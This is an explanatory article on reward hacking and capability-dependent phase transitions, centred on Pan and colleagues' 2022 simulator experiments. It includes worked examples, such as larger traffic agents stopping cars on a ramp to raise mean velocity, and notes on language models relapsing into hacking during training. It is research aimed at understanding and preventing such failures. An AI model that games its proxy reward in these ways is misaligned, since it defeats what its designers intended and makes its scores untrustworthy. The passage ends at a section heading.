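# Capability-dependent phase transitions in reward hacking

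## Proxy reward, true reward and the meaning of a phase transition

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system scores well on the measure used to train it but does worse at the task its designers intended. Sometimes the damage grows gradually as systems become more capable. In other cases nothing seems wrong until a system passes some level of capability, when its behaviour changes in kind and its performance on the intended task drops sharply. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found four such drops in simulations with nine deliberately flawed scores and called them phase transitions, a term from physics.

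### Agents, policies and the scores that train them

Most of the early evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a traffic simulator. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. It picks actions according to its policy, which is now usually a neural network. Training runs the policy and adjusts the network's weights to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. In the standard formulation, which Murphy (2024) gives in *Reinforcement Learning*, the goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. A good policy may therefore give up reward now for more of it later, though most versions of the formulation discount distant rewards somewhat. One complete run of a policy in its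 environment is a rollout. Because environments involve chance, researchers average over several rollouts to estimate how good a policy is.

The reward is the only part of this procedure that refers to what the designers want. They therefore have to express their aims as a number, and for most real tasks they can't do it fully. Pan and colleagues point out that such tasks have many requirements, which often conflict, so designers use something easier to measure or optimise. Their example is a recommender system that should serve its users' subjective well-being, which is hard to measure, so engineers count clicks or minutes watched instead.

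The proxy reward is the score that the agent learns to maximise, and the true reward is the score that expresses what the designers want. In an experiment, researchers define both, train on the proxy alone, and use the true reward only for evaluation. Outside the laboratory, there may be no true reward that anyone can compute, which is why designers need a proxy.

A proxy reward usually seems sensible at first. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that designers imagine a range of ordinary behaviour and pick a reward that tracks their goal within that range. Average speed, for example, is a fair measure of traffic flow as long as everyone drives roughly as people do. The proxy can become unreliable when training moves the agent outside the range the designers imagined. Language models have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a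 survey, describes how training compresses a rich aim, covering truthfulness, tone and safety, into a simple score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score.

### When a proxy is hackable

Reward hacking, then, means gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers true reward. An agent that does badly by both measures is merely a poor agent. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal version: a proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In symbols, there must be two policies π and π′ such that

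J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected total reward of a policy.

Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen, no change of policy can raise the proxy and lower the true reward, so the omission is harmless in this sense. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) than for cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2). A proxy can also be hackable because it ignores how much more one room is worth than another. A proxy that counts all rooms equally is safe when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable when they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

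Safe proxies of this kind turn out to be rare, for a geometric reason. The total reward of a policy is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is the policy's occupancy measure: how often, with later steps discounted, the policy takes that action in that state. A reward function therefore acts like a direction in the space of occupancy measures. Two different directions always leave room for a move that gains by one and loses by the other, and an agent free to adopt any policy can make that move. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, Skalse and colleagues proved that the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones, where one of the two rewards is the same for every policy, and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

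Hacking is easier to avoid when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem about this case in corrected form. If the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on one line, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Hackability therefore depends on which policies are available. Adding policies can create a harmful pair but never remove one, so a proxy that is safe for an agent with few options may be unsafe for an agent with more.

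The definition is strict and concerns only whether a harmful change is possible, not whether training will find it or how much true reward would be lost. Laidlaw and colleagues consider it too restrictive, since hardly any realistic proxy could satisfy it. Their alternative starts from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations the base policy encounters. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement rules out cases such as training on the true reward with its sign reversed, which is not a reasonable proxy.

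Whether an agent counts as reward hacking can depend on the baseline. Pan and colleagues compare more capable agents with less capable ones. If a large agent earns less true reward than a small one but more than human drivers, it has hacked its reward by their comparison but not by Laidlaw's, which uses the human drivers as the baseline. The comparison between agents is the useful one for studying thresholds.

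### Capability as a range of policies

From here on, capability means what Pan and colleagues call optimization power, "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to". The everyday sense, doing a job well, would not work here because the question is whether a more capable agent can do the job worse. Pan and colleagues name four things that determine optimization power.

Model size, the number of adjustable weights in the network, determines how complicated a policy the agent can represent. The number of training steps determines how long the search for a better policy lasts. Action resolution determines how finely the agent can act. For example, a car that can choose any acceleration has options that a car limited to a few widely spaced values lacks. Observation quality determines which situations the agent can tell apart and therefore respond to differently.

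These four measures stand in for the number of policies an agent can reach, which nobody counts, and they need not change together. Pan and colleagues note that larger models do not always make more capable agents, so they used the other three measures to check their results from model size.

### Four curves

In the 2022 paper, a phase transition is a sharp fall in true reward at some capability threshold, together with a qualitative change in the agent's behaviour at the same threshold. At one point the paper uses the term more loosely, for the sudden drops themselves, and adds that behaviour "typically" shifts with them. It is better to require both parts, because a sharp fall alone may come from the scoring, and a change of behaviour alone may be an improvement. For example, if the true reward includes a heavy penalty above a speed limit, an agent that drives very slightly faster can lose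 a lot of reward without doing anything new.

The invented numbers below show how a phase transition differs from similar patterns. Each row covers six agents in order of capability, and the proxy reward rises from each agent to the next.

| Curve | True reward, least to most capable agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards rise | 20, 28, 35, 41, 46, 50 | Serves both measures better |
| Gradual decline | 50, 43, 36, 28, 20, 12 | Drifts further from the intended task |
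| Rise, then smooth fall | 20, 35, 44, 46, 41, 33 | Improves, then drifts |
| Phase transition | 48, 50, 49, 50, 12, 11 | New strategy from the fifth agent on |

The first row shows no reward hacking, even though the proxy may be imperfect. The gradual decline and the phase transition have almost the same total loss, so they have to be distinguished by how the loss is spread over the range and by whether the fifth agent does something that the fourth did not. The 2022 paper sets no numerical criterion for "sharp". It marks the thresholds on its graphs and then examines what the agents on either side were doing.

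The third row is the easiest to confuse with a phase transition, partly because of its vocabulary. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They proved that as n grows, the expected true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the "hacking threshold". Increasing n past this point lowers the expected true reward, but the curve need not jump, and the model that writes the answers stays the same.

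### Between agents and within one training run

The horizontal axis in a graph of true reward against capability can represent either many agents of different capability, each trained to completion, or a single agent at different points in its training. Pan and colleagues drew both kinds of graph. Each point on their graphs of model size is a separate agent, while their graph of training steps tracks one agent on an Atari game. Because they count training steps as a measure of capability, readers can easily assume that both kinds of graph show the same thing.

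Skalse and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a single curve in which optimising the proxy first raises both rewards and then brings a "sudden phase transition". They cite the 2022 paper by Pan and colleagues as showing plots of this sort, but the drops marked as phase transitions in that paper lay between models of different size. A drop between two models does not imply that the larger one ever behaved well during its own training, because it may have gone straight to the bad strategy. By contrast, if an agent's true reward collapses halfway through training, its developers can go back to an earlier version, whatever the agent's size.

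Recent work on language models includes both comparisons between models and studies of change during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) compares models in a coding environment and reports a scale threshold. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) follows individual models through training and finds three stages. In the last stage, a model returns to hacking after a period of solving problems legitimately. The onset of this relapse also depended on how much reward the model could earn honestly. With easier problems, one of the two models never relapsed, and when the experimenters limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, the relapse came sooner. The point in training when hacking begins is therefore a poor guide to how capable a model must be before it hacks.

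### What the term takes from physics

The 2022 paper borrows the term "phase transition" from physics, where a small change in conditions can produce a change in kind, as when water reaches its boiling point and turns to steam. It cites the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More is different" and argues that because phase transitions occur throughout science, we should expect surprises in machine learning too. It does not claim that the mathematical theory physicists attach to the term applies.

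That theory has stricter requirements. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) sets out its vocabulary for neural networks. A phase is a regime of qualitatively stable behaviour. A control parameter, such as temperature, moves the system between phases, and an order parameter distinguishes them, as magnetisation does for a magnet. The order parameter jumps in a first-order transition and grows continuously from zero in a second-order one. A rapid but smooth change that meets neither description is a crossover. Strictly, a phase transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system, because the change is smoothed out in finite systems. The paper derives such a limit for a small network that learns to copy the preceding item in a sequence, with the amount of training data as the control parameter.

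Capability acts as the control parameter in the reward-hacking experiments, but they otherwise bear little resemblance to studies of phase transitions in physics. Pan and colleagues define no order parameter, take no large-system limit and report no critical exponents, the numbers that describe how quantities grow or vanish near a transition. Under the strict definitions, one could not use results from a few dozen finite agents to distinguish a rounded-off transition from a crossover. Other research on neural networks does attempt this kind of analysis. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that used the fraction of still-active degrees of freedom among a network's weights as an order parameter and measured exponents that matched predictions from physics.

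Even a looser comparison to physical phase transitions has critics. A review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), finds the analogy fruitful but describes the phenomena only as "phase-transition-like". In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object that sudden gains in language models may have no clear phases on either side, and may look smooth under a different metric. The first objection is weaker for reward hacking in a simulator, where a person can watch two agents and describe two strategies. The second could apply to any score. Krakauer and colleagues also note that temperature is one quantity, whereas a model's "scale" combines many. Pan and colleagues likewise changed both the width and depth of their networks in the 2022 experiments, so a threshold in the number of weights need not be a threshold in any one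 property of the agent.

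## The 2022 experiment that reported the sharp drops

Researchers had reported many cases of reward hacking before 2022, but Pan and colleagues noted in a paper at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations that nobody had examined the problem systematically. Separate cases reveal little about the effect of capability because the agents, tasks and rewards all differ. Pan and colleagues instead kept a task and its flawed reward the same and changed the agent.

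### Training on one reward and measuring two

For each case, the researchers wrote a true reward and a deliberately flawed proxy for the same simulator. They trained agents with networks of different sizes on the proxy and plotted both rewards against the number of weights. Ordinary failures, such as unstable training, would usually lower both rewards, so the proxy curve helps rule them out.

The agents in these experiments have two kinds of network. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, and the training algorithm uses these estimates to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The agent no longer needs the critic once training ends. Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of both networks together, so the largest agents had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many weights as the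 smallest, depending on the simulator. The larger agents could represent more complicated policies and also had a larger critic to guide training, and the design does not separate these two advantages.

The training algorithm depended on the simulator. For traffic and the epidemic, Pan and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update to the policy small. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that PPO compares how likely an action is under the new and old policies, and removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1. For glucose control they used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains the agent to earn reward while acting as randomly as possible, so that it keeps exploring (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, *Soft Actor-Critic*, 2018). For the Atari game they used IMPALA, a system for training on many machines at once. Many copies of an agent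 gather experience and send it to a central learner, which corrects for the copies' slightly outdated policies (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, *IMPALA*, 2018). Each simulator had one algorithm, so the algorithm cannot explain a difference between a small and a large agent on the same task, though it could contribute to differences between tasks.

### Four simulators

The traffic experiments use Flow (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017), a framework for studying roads that automated and human-driven cars share. It runs on SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. The simulated human drivers follow a fixed rule of going as fast as they can but slowing down when they get too close to the car in front. The agent chooses how hard each automated car accelerates or brakes, based on the positions and speeds of that car and the cars directly ahead and behind. The true reward favours short commutes and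 little acceleration, and in one case it also penalises lane changes.

Pan and colleagues used two road layouts that both appear in *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic* (Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2018). In one, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. In the other, four lanes narrow to two and then to one. *Autonomous vehicles for social good* (Vinitsky, 2019) describes this second layout as a toy model of the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland. Automated cars made up between 7% and 25% of the traffic in these benchmarks, yet they had a large influence on the other vehicles. With one automated car in ten, 35% more vehicles got through the bottleneck than with human drivers alone. Vinitsky also noticed that an agent could raise the flow significantly by blocking a lane, though this harmed the drivers stuck in it. An agent in the simulator could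 therefore score well with strategies that few road authorities would accept, even before anyone added a flaw to the reward.

Pan and colleagues took their epidemic simulator from *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020). It simulates individual people, typically in a town of 1,000, as they move between homes, offices, schools, shops and a hospital and infect one another. The agent plays the government. Each day it receives incomplete and error-prone test results, but not the true number of infections, and can then raise, lower or keep the current stage of regulation. The five stages range from stage 0, which imposes no restrictions, to stage 4, which bans gatherings, cuts contacts by 70% and closes schools, offices, hair salons and all shops except grocery stores.

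Pan and colleagues say the population and the course of infection are based on data from Austin, Texas. But according to the parameter tables that Kompella and colleagues published, they used Austin hospital records only to set how long patients took to recover or die in hospital. They fitted the spread of the virus roughly to Swedish figures and guessed many other values. The simulator is better understood as a model of a generic small town than of Austin.

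Their original reward had two main parts, a penalty when critically ill patients exceeded the hospital's capacity and a smaller penalty that grew with the strictness of the regulations. They called the penalty for each stage of regulation arbitrary and expected real policymakers to substitute their own figures. The true reward in the 2022 experiment balances health, economic and political costs.

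The diabetes simulator comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020). It models people with type 1 diabetes, who cannot produce insulin and have to take it in doses. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages health over time, and too much can cause a coma or death. Every five minutes, the agent receives the previous four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose. The readings are noisy, and the agent gets no information about when the patient eats. The 30 virtual patients are ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults.

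Fox and colleagues rewarded their agent for keeping a measure of health risk low. On this measure, a glucose level of 70 milligrams per decilitre is at least as risky as one of 280, because low glucose becomes dangerous quickly. They found that, because the reward was always negative, an agent could limit its losses by driving the patient's glucose to an extreme level, which ended the run early. They closed this loophole with a penalty of 100,000 for any run that ended this way. Pan and colleagues used a different true reward for this simulator, the patient's expected cost.

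The Atari game Riverraid has much simpler aims. The player flies a jet along a river and shoots at targets. The agent sees the raw pixels of the screen and has 18 actions, which combine directions of movement with firing. According to the Farama Foundation's *Riverraid* documentation, points are the only reward, from 30 for a tanker to 500 for a bridge. The player loses a jet by hitting the bank or an enemy, or by running out of fuel. Even the ordinary score involves a trade-off, because the player can either destroy a fuel depot for 80 points or fly over it to refuel. In the 2022 experiment, the true reward depends on both points and smooth movement.

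### Three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws in their proxies into three kinds. In misweighting, the proxy includes the same aims as the true reward but gets their relative importance wrong, for example by penalising acceleration too lightly. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to measure the same concept, such as average speed instead of commute time for congestion. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

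The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Pan and colleagues class a proxy that ignores political cost as an ontological error, though one could equally call it misweighting with the weight set to zero. It is also not always obvious which of two measures should be the true one. Vinitsky scored the merge benchmark by average speed and counted it among the metrics that matter for congestion, while Pan and colleagues treated average speed as the flawed proxy. Commute time is probably closer to what drivers care about, but the experimenters chose it as the true reward, so a drop in true reward means a drop on the measure they chose.

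### Nine proxies and their results

The nine proxies produced the following results as the networks grew.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Does true reward fall? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
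| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of expected cost | Ontological | Yes | No |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |

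True reward fell in five cases, and Pan and colleagues identified a phase transition in four of them, three in traffic and one in the epidemic. In one of the traffic cases, the larger agents kept cars from merging. In the fifth case, glucose control, true reward declined gradually. (The paper's summary table lists that task's aim as reducing health risk, but the analysis uses expected cost as the true reward.) In the remaining four cases, true reward did not fall with larger networks, and there was no transition.

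Misweighting lowered true reward in only one of four cases, while ontological errors lowered it in three of four, and the single scope error also lowered it. One possible reason is that a misweighted proxy still penalizes the agent for neglecting each aim, whereas the other errors can leave an aim out of the score altogether. There are too few cases to establish this, however, and a wrong weight was enough to cause a sharp drop with the lane-change proxy.

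A "no" in the table means only that training did not lead larger networks to a harmful exploit within the sizes tried. It does not mean that the proxy is unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. Still, the four harmless results show that a flawed reward and a much larger network together are not always enough to produce hacking in practice.

All of these verdicts, and so the counts of five and four, apply only to model size, not to the other three measures of capability. A proxy that caused no loss as the network grew could still cause one when an agent trained for longer or had finer control over its actions.

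The flaws were deliberate, but some resemble choices that other researchers had made in earnest. The glucose proxy is health risk, which Fox and colleagues had used as their reward. The epidemic proxy that ignores political cost has the same two main concerns as Kompella and colleagues' original reward. In those cases, the agents lost true reward while training on a proxy that a competent designer might write, and the true reward included an aim that the original designers had not.

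Pan and colleagues found phase transitions in four of their nine cases, but this proportion does not estimate how often flawed rewards produce them. They picked the simulators and built the cases by hand instead of sampling from rewards that people use in practice. Traffic supplied four of the cases and three of the transitions, while the other five cases produced one transition, so the proportion depends heavily on how many traffic proxies they wrote.

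## Traffic control, where larger models stop cars from merging

Three of the four phase transitions came from the traffic simulator. Pan and colleagues opened their paper with one of them, the highway merge, where the proxy replaces mean commute time with mean velocity. Both averages cover all the cars, including those on the ramp.

Agents with smaller networks merge their cars onto the highway. The cars already there slow down slightly to make room, and every car arrives. Agents with larger networks stop their cars on the ramp and leave them there, so highway traffic flows faster because it doesn't have to make room. The highway cars greatly outnumber the cars on the ramp, so the mean velocity of all the cars goes up. But the halted cars never arrive, so mean commute time goes up too.

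Laidlaw and colleagues later trained agents on the same merge with the same proxy and got the same behaviour. They add that a car stopped on the ramp blocks the cars behind it, so those cars' commute times grow for as long as the simulation runs. The agents began as imitations of the human-driver model, which almost never stops permanently on a ramp, so training on mean velocity taught agents that could already merge to stop instead. The imitation scored about −2,300 on the true reward, compared with about −900 for an agent trained on the true reward and about −57,000 for one trained on the proxy. The researchers tuned the training settings to ensure that reward hacking occurred, and they used a single network size. The result therefore confirms that stopping raises the proxy reward, but it provides no evidence about how large a network must be to find the strategy.

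### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Twenty cars are on a highway, and one car, which the agent controls, is on the ramp. Each has 1 km to travel. If the ramp car merges, all 21 cars drive at 20 metres per second (m/s), so the mean velocity is 20 m/s and the mean commute time is 50 seconds. If the ramp car stops, the other twenty speed up to 25 m/s, and the mean velocity becomes

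(20 × 25 + 1 × 0) / 21 ≈ 23.8 m/s.

By the proxy, stopping is 19% better than merging. The twenty highway cars now need only 40 seconds each, but the ramp car never arrives, so its commute needs a stand-in figure. At 1,000 seconds, the mean commute time is

(20 × 40 + 1 × 1,000) / 21 ≈ 86 seconds,

which is 71% longer than before.

Mean velocity and mean commute time can diverge because travel time is distance divided by speed. If one car in 21 slows from 5 m/s to a standstill, the mean velocity falls by less than 0.25 m/s, but that car's travel time over a kilometre goes from 200 seconds to infinity. Mean velocity is a good guide to mean commute time when all the cars drive at similar speeds, but not when a few are far slower than the rest.

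The exploit works only when the ramp has much less traffic than the highway. At these speeds, stopping cars on the ramp raises the mean velocity only if there are more than four highway cars for each stopped car. With twenty highway cars, a queue of five on the ramp would cancel the gain exactly, since 20 × 25 / 25 = 20.

The size of the loss also depends on the commute time assigned to the car that never arrives. If the example used 250 seconds instead of 1,000, stopping and merging would tie at a mean of 50 seconds, and with any lower figure the true reward would favour stopping. In a simulator, this figure depends on the length of the run. A longer run makes the same behaviour look worse because the stopped cars have waited longer. The experimenters' choices therefore partly determine how far the true reward drops, but they don't explain the change from merging to stopping.

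### Why there may be nothing between merging and stopping

If behavior worsened gradually with network size, some networks would do something between merging cleanly and stopping permanently. The most obvious possibility is merging slowly. Suppose the ramp car enters the highway at 10 m/s and the cars behind it have to brake, so that the highway traffic averages 15 m/s.

| What the ramp car does | Highway cars | Ramp car | Mean velocity | Mean commute time |
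|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges at the speed of traffic | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 50 s |
| Merges slowly | 15 m/s | 10 m/s | 14.8 m/s | 68 s |
| Stops on the ramp | 25 m/s | 0 m/s | 23.8 m/s | 86 s |

Merging slowly gives commute times between those of the other two policies, but the lowest mean velocity of the three. Because the agent learns to maximise mean velocity, it will not replace merging at the speed of traffic with merging slowly. When it finds a policy with a higher mean velocity, it switches directly to the one with the longest commutes.

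The car could also wait on the ramp and then merge. But while the highway stays busy, waiting longer always earns more proxy reward, because the mean velocity is 23.8 m/s in every second of waiting and at most 20 m/s afterwards. An agent could instead stop in some runs and merge in others. If it stopped in half of them, it would average 21.9 m/s and 68 seconds, halfway by both measures, but would gain proxy reward by stopping more often. Intermediate behaviour is still possible, since training can end before an agent reaches the best policy it could have found, but the proxy reward creates no incentive to stay there.

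Laidlaw's experiments provide some evidence that the simulator works the same way. In some training runs, Laidlaw and colleagues subtracted from the proxy reward a penalty for departing from human-like driving. The penalty pulls the agent towards merging while the proxy pulls it towards stopping, so one might expect compromises if good ones exist. They tried 60 combinations of penalty type and strength, with five runs of each, and published the median true reward for each combination. Every median was either between about −1,000 and −2,500 or between about −42,000 and −62,000. The median of five runs is the score of an actual run, so these are 60 runs, none of which scored between the two groups.

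The switch was also abrupt. With one type of penalty, doubling the strength moved the median from about −54,000 to about −1,400. At the stronger setting, the standard deviation across the five runs was about 30,000, which is consistent with some agents still stopping on the ramp while others merged. This experiment varied a penalty and kept the network the same, so it doesn't show where a threshold in network size would lie. But it suggests that agents in this simulator tend to end up with one strategy or the other.

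It is less clear why the smaller networks did not learn to stop too. Constant braking is about the simplest policy a car can have, and a network needs very few weights to represent it. (If the agent also controls cars on the highway, it has to keep those moving, which is a little harder.) The smaller agents may not have found the strategy. In the example, an agent that tries merging more slowly loses proxy reward, so small adjustments lead it back to merging at the speed of traffic. Larger networks, or the larger critics that came with them, may have made it easier to get past this dip in reward. Pan and colleagues did not test these explanations. If the dip is the reason, network size mattered here because it changed which policies training could find, and the complexity of the final policy had little to do with it.

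### Speed near the merge, lane changes and acceleration

Pan and colleagues mark the threshold in the merge case on a graph but give no figure for it in the text. They also built a benchmark from their trained agents to test methods for detecting bad behaviour, and it gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. One author labelled each agent acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of other agents, and the benchmark leaves out the ambiguous ones. For each case it also includes a trusted agent, whose behaviour people have checked and found acceptable.

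| Flaw in the proxy | Phase transition? | Agents labelled problematic | Hidden layers of the trusted agent | Does the paper describe the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | 7 of 23 | One layer of 4 units | Yes |
| Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | 9 of 16 | Two layers of 16 | No |
| Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | 9 of 12 | Two layers of 64 | No |
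| Penalises acceleration too little | No | 7 of 10 | Two layers of 96 | No |

A network with four hidden units was thus enough for an acceptable merge. If true reward drops only once as the network grows, the drop comes above that size. The counts cannot show how sharp the drop is, because the benchmark omits ambiguous agents, and agents with middling scores are the most likely to have been ambiguous.

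When the proxy measures speed only near the merge, an agent could plausibly exploit it by holding cars up somewhere else. In the worked example, if the ramp car stopped before it reached the monitored stretch, its speed of zero would not count, and the proxy would record 25 m/s instead of 23.8. Stopping would then raise the proxy no matter how many cars were waiting on the ramp, as long as they all waited outside that stretch. This is a guess, because the paper reports the transition but doesn't describe how the larger agents drove.

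Of the two misweighted proxies, the one for acceleration is the easier to analyse. In the paper's illustration, the true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which stands for carbon emissions. Suppose each unit of acceleration counts as w seconds of commuting in the true reward but only w′ seconds in the proxy, with w′ smaller than w. A change in driving that saves s seconds and adds an amount ΔA of acceleration raises the proxy and lowers the true reward only if

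w′ΔA < s < wΔA.

If w is 10 and w′ is 2, a change that adds one unit of acceleration raises the proxy only if it saves more than 2 seconds, and lowers the true reward only if it saves less than 10. When it does both, the loss in true reward is wΔA − s, where s is the time saved. This is always less than (w − w′)ΔA, or 8 seconds per unit of acceleration here. The loss from a car stuck on a ramp has no such limit, because the car's commute time grows for as long as the run lasts.

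Pan and colleagues found that the two rewards stayed highly correlated with each other under this proxy, which caused no loss, whereas they were negatively correlated in the merge case. The benchmark still labels seven of the ten agents in the no-loss case problematic. The finding of no loss concerns only the trend as networks grow, and an agent can also earn a low true reward by driving badly on both measures. The trusted network here is the largest of the four, so the problematic agents may include small ones that never learned to drive well. The published counts are not broken down by network size, so they cannot be used to check this.

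The lane-change proxy has the same algebraic form, with lane changes in place of acceleration, so the same kind of ceiling applies to the loss per lane change. Yet here true reward fell sharply. These agents also drove on a different road, through the narrowing lanes of the bottleneck, with one to four automated cars among ten to twenty human-driven ones. Cars have to change lanes to get through, so extra lane changes may save more time there than extra acceleration does at a merge. Since both the penalty and the road changed, comparing the two cases cannot show which change made the difference.

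How the agents gained from lane changes is also unclear. If an agent controls only acceleration, as the paper describes, it could affect lane changes only through its speed, for example by leaving a gap that other cars move into. The larger agents may have found a new way through the bottleneck, or they may have done more of what the smaller ones did and incurred a larger penalty. Only the first would count as a phase transition in the stricter sense.

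## Pandemic policy, glucose control and an Atari game

The fourth phase transition, in the epidemic simulator, raises the same doubt as the lane-change proxy, but this time Pan and colleagues describe what the agents did.

### Restrictions before the public sees a crisis

In the pandemic task, the agent plays the government. Its proxy reward includes public health and the economic cost of restrictions but not the political damage they cause. An agent with a larger network tightens the rules much sooner than one with a smaller network. This keeps both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger agent scores better on the proxy. But its restrictions peak while hospitals still look quiet, and Pan and colleagues argue that strict rules without clear signs of infection may cause public unrest.

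How bad this looks depends on the size of the political cost. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, print a formula for it that they attribute to Pan and colleagues. On a day when the agent raises the stage, the true reward falls by

10 × ((0.005 − ρ) / 0.005)² if ρ is below 0.005, and by nothing otherwise,

where ρ is the share of the population that was infected, critically ill or dead the day before. The remaining terms are the same in both rewards. Each day costs 10 times the share of people who are critically ill, plus up to 0.1 for the strictness of the rules, and each change of stage costs 0.02.

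In a town of 1,000 people, the cut-off of 0.005 is five people. The penalty for raising the stage is 0.4 when four people are infected, 3.6 when two are infected, and 10 when nobody is infected. By comparison, the penalty is 0.1 for a day at the strictest stage and 0.01 a day for one critically ill patient. Raising the stage once with no infections therefore carries the same penalty as 100 days at the strictest stage.

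The example below applies these weights to two invented governments in such a town. It ignores the few days each spends moving between stages.

| | Tightens early | Tightens late |
|---|---|---|
| People infected at each tightening | 1 | 20 |
| Restrictions | Stage 3 for 30 days | Stage 4 for 60 days |
| Total days of critical illness | 50 | 400 |
| Health cost | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Cost of restrictions | 1.9 | 6.0 |
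| Cost of changing stage | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Proxy reward** | **−2.6** | **−10.2** |
| Political cost | 19.2 | 0 |
| **True reward** | **−21.8** | **−10.2** |

The early government has an eighth of the critical illness and half the days of lockdown, yet its true reward is about half as good. If the weight on political cost were below about 4 rather than 10, the early government would score better on both measures. Pan and colleagues cite research for the claim that early rules can cause unrest, but they don't explain why the penalty should be this large. A reader who thinks governments should act before hospitals fill up could reasonably say the larger network has the better policy.

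The formula is also a rough measure of what the public would resent. It depends on the number of infections, whereas people mostly notice full hospitals. It also counts deaths, and that number never falls. Once five people in the town of 1,000 have died, the agent can therefore tighten the rules without a political penalty for the rest of the run, even if nobody is still infected.

### Does earlier tightening count as a phase transition?

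Pan and colleagues count the case as a phase transition because the true reward drops sharply and the larger agent behaves differently. The smaller agent reacts to an outbreak once it is visible, while the larger one prevents it from becoming visible. These could be described as two different strategies, or as the same strategy started earlier by the larger agent, which is a difference of degree. The change in behavior is much clearer when an agent stops a car on a ramp instead of merging.

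The scoring alone could also produce a sharp drop. If infections double every three days, a town goes from one case to five in about a week. In the example, a government that tightened a week later would avoid the entire political cost of 19.2. A modest difference in when two networks tighten could therefore cause a large fall in true reward. The published comparison of behaviour includes only one smaller and one larger agent, so it can't show whether networks of intermediate size tighten at intermediate times.

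The benchmark that Pan and colleagues built from their trained agents includes 13 agents from this case. They labelled six problematic and seven acceptable, so both outcomes were common. The trusted agent has two hidden layers of 16 units, so a small network was enough for an acceptable policy. As in the traffic cases, these counts can't show how sharp the drop was.

Later experiments support the loss of true reward but not the threshold. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents of a single size on a proxy that left out political cost. The agents started as imitations of hand-written strategies and of strategies that real governments had used. Training on the proxy lowered the true reward from −12.3 for the initial imitation to a median of −29.6, while training on the true reward raised it to −2.7.

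Accounts of the resulting behaviour differ, however. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill say the reward without political cost encourages strict rules even when few people are infected. That doesn't fit well with the low average restrictions in the 2022 paper or with the reward's formula, which penalises strictness every day. Different agents may have learned different policies from this reward, some tightening rules early and then relaxing them, others staying strict.

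Kompella and colleagues, who built the simulator, had seen no problem with rewarding only health and the economy. They reported that their trained agent beat the best hand-written strategy on every measure they used, none of which was political. They had also assumed that the government would not act until at least five people were infected, so their agent could not have locked down before the first cases appeared, whatever its network size. In their town of 1,000, five infections is exactly the level at which the political penalty in the later formula disappears. The 2022 paper doesn't mention a minimum number of infections before the government can act.

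### Undervaluing health caused no loss

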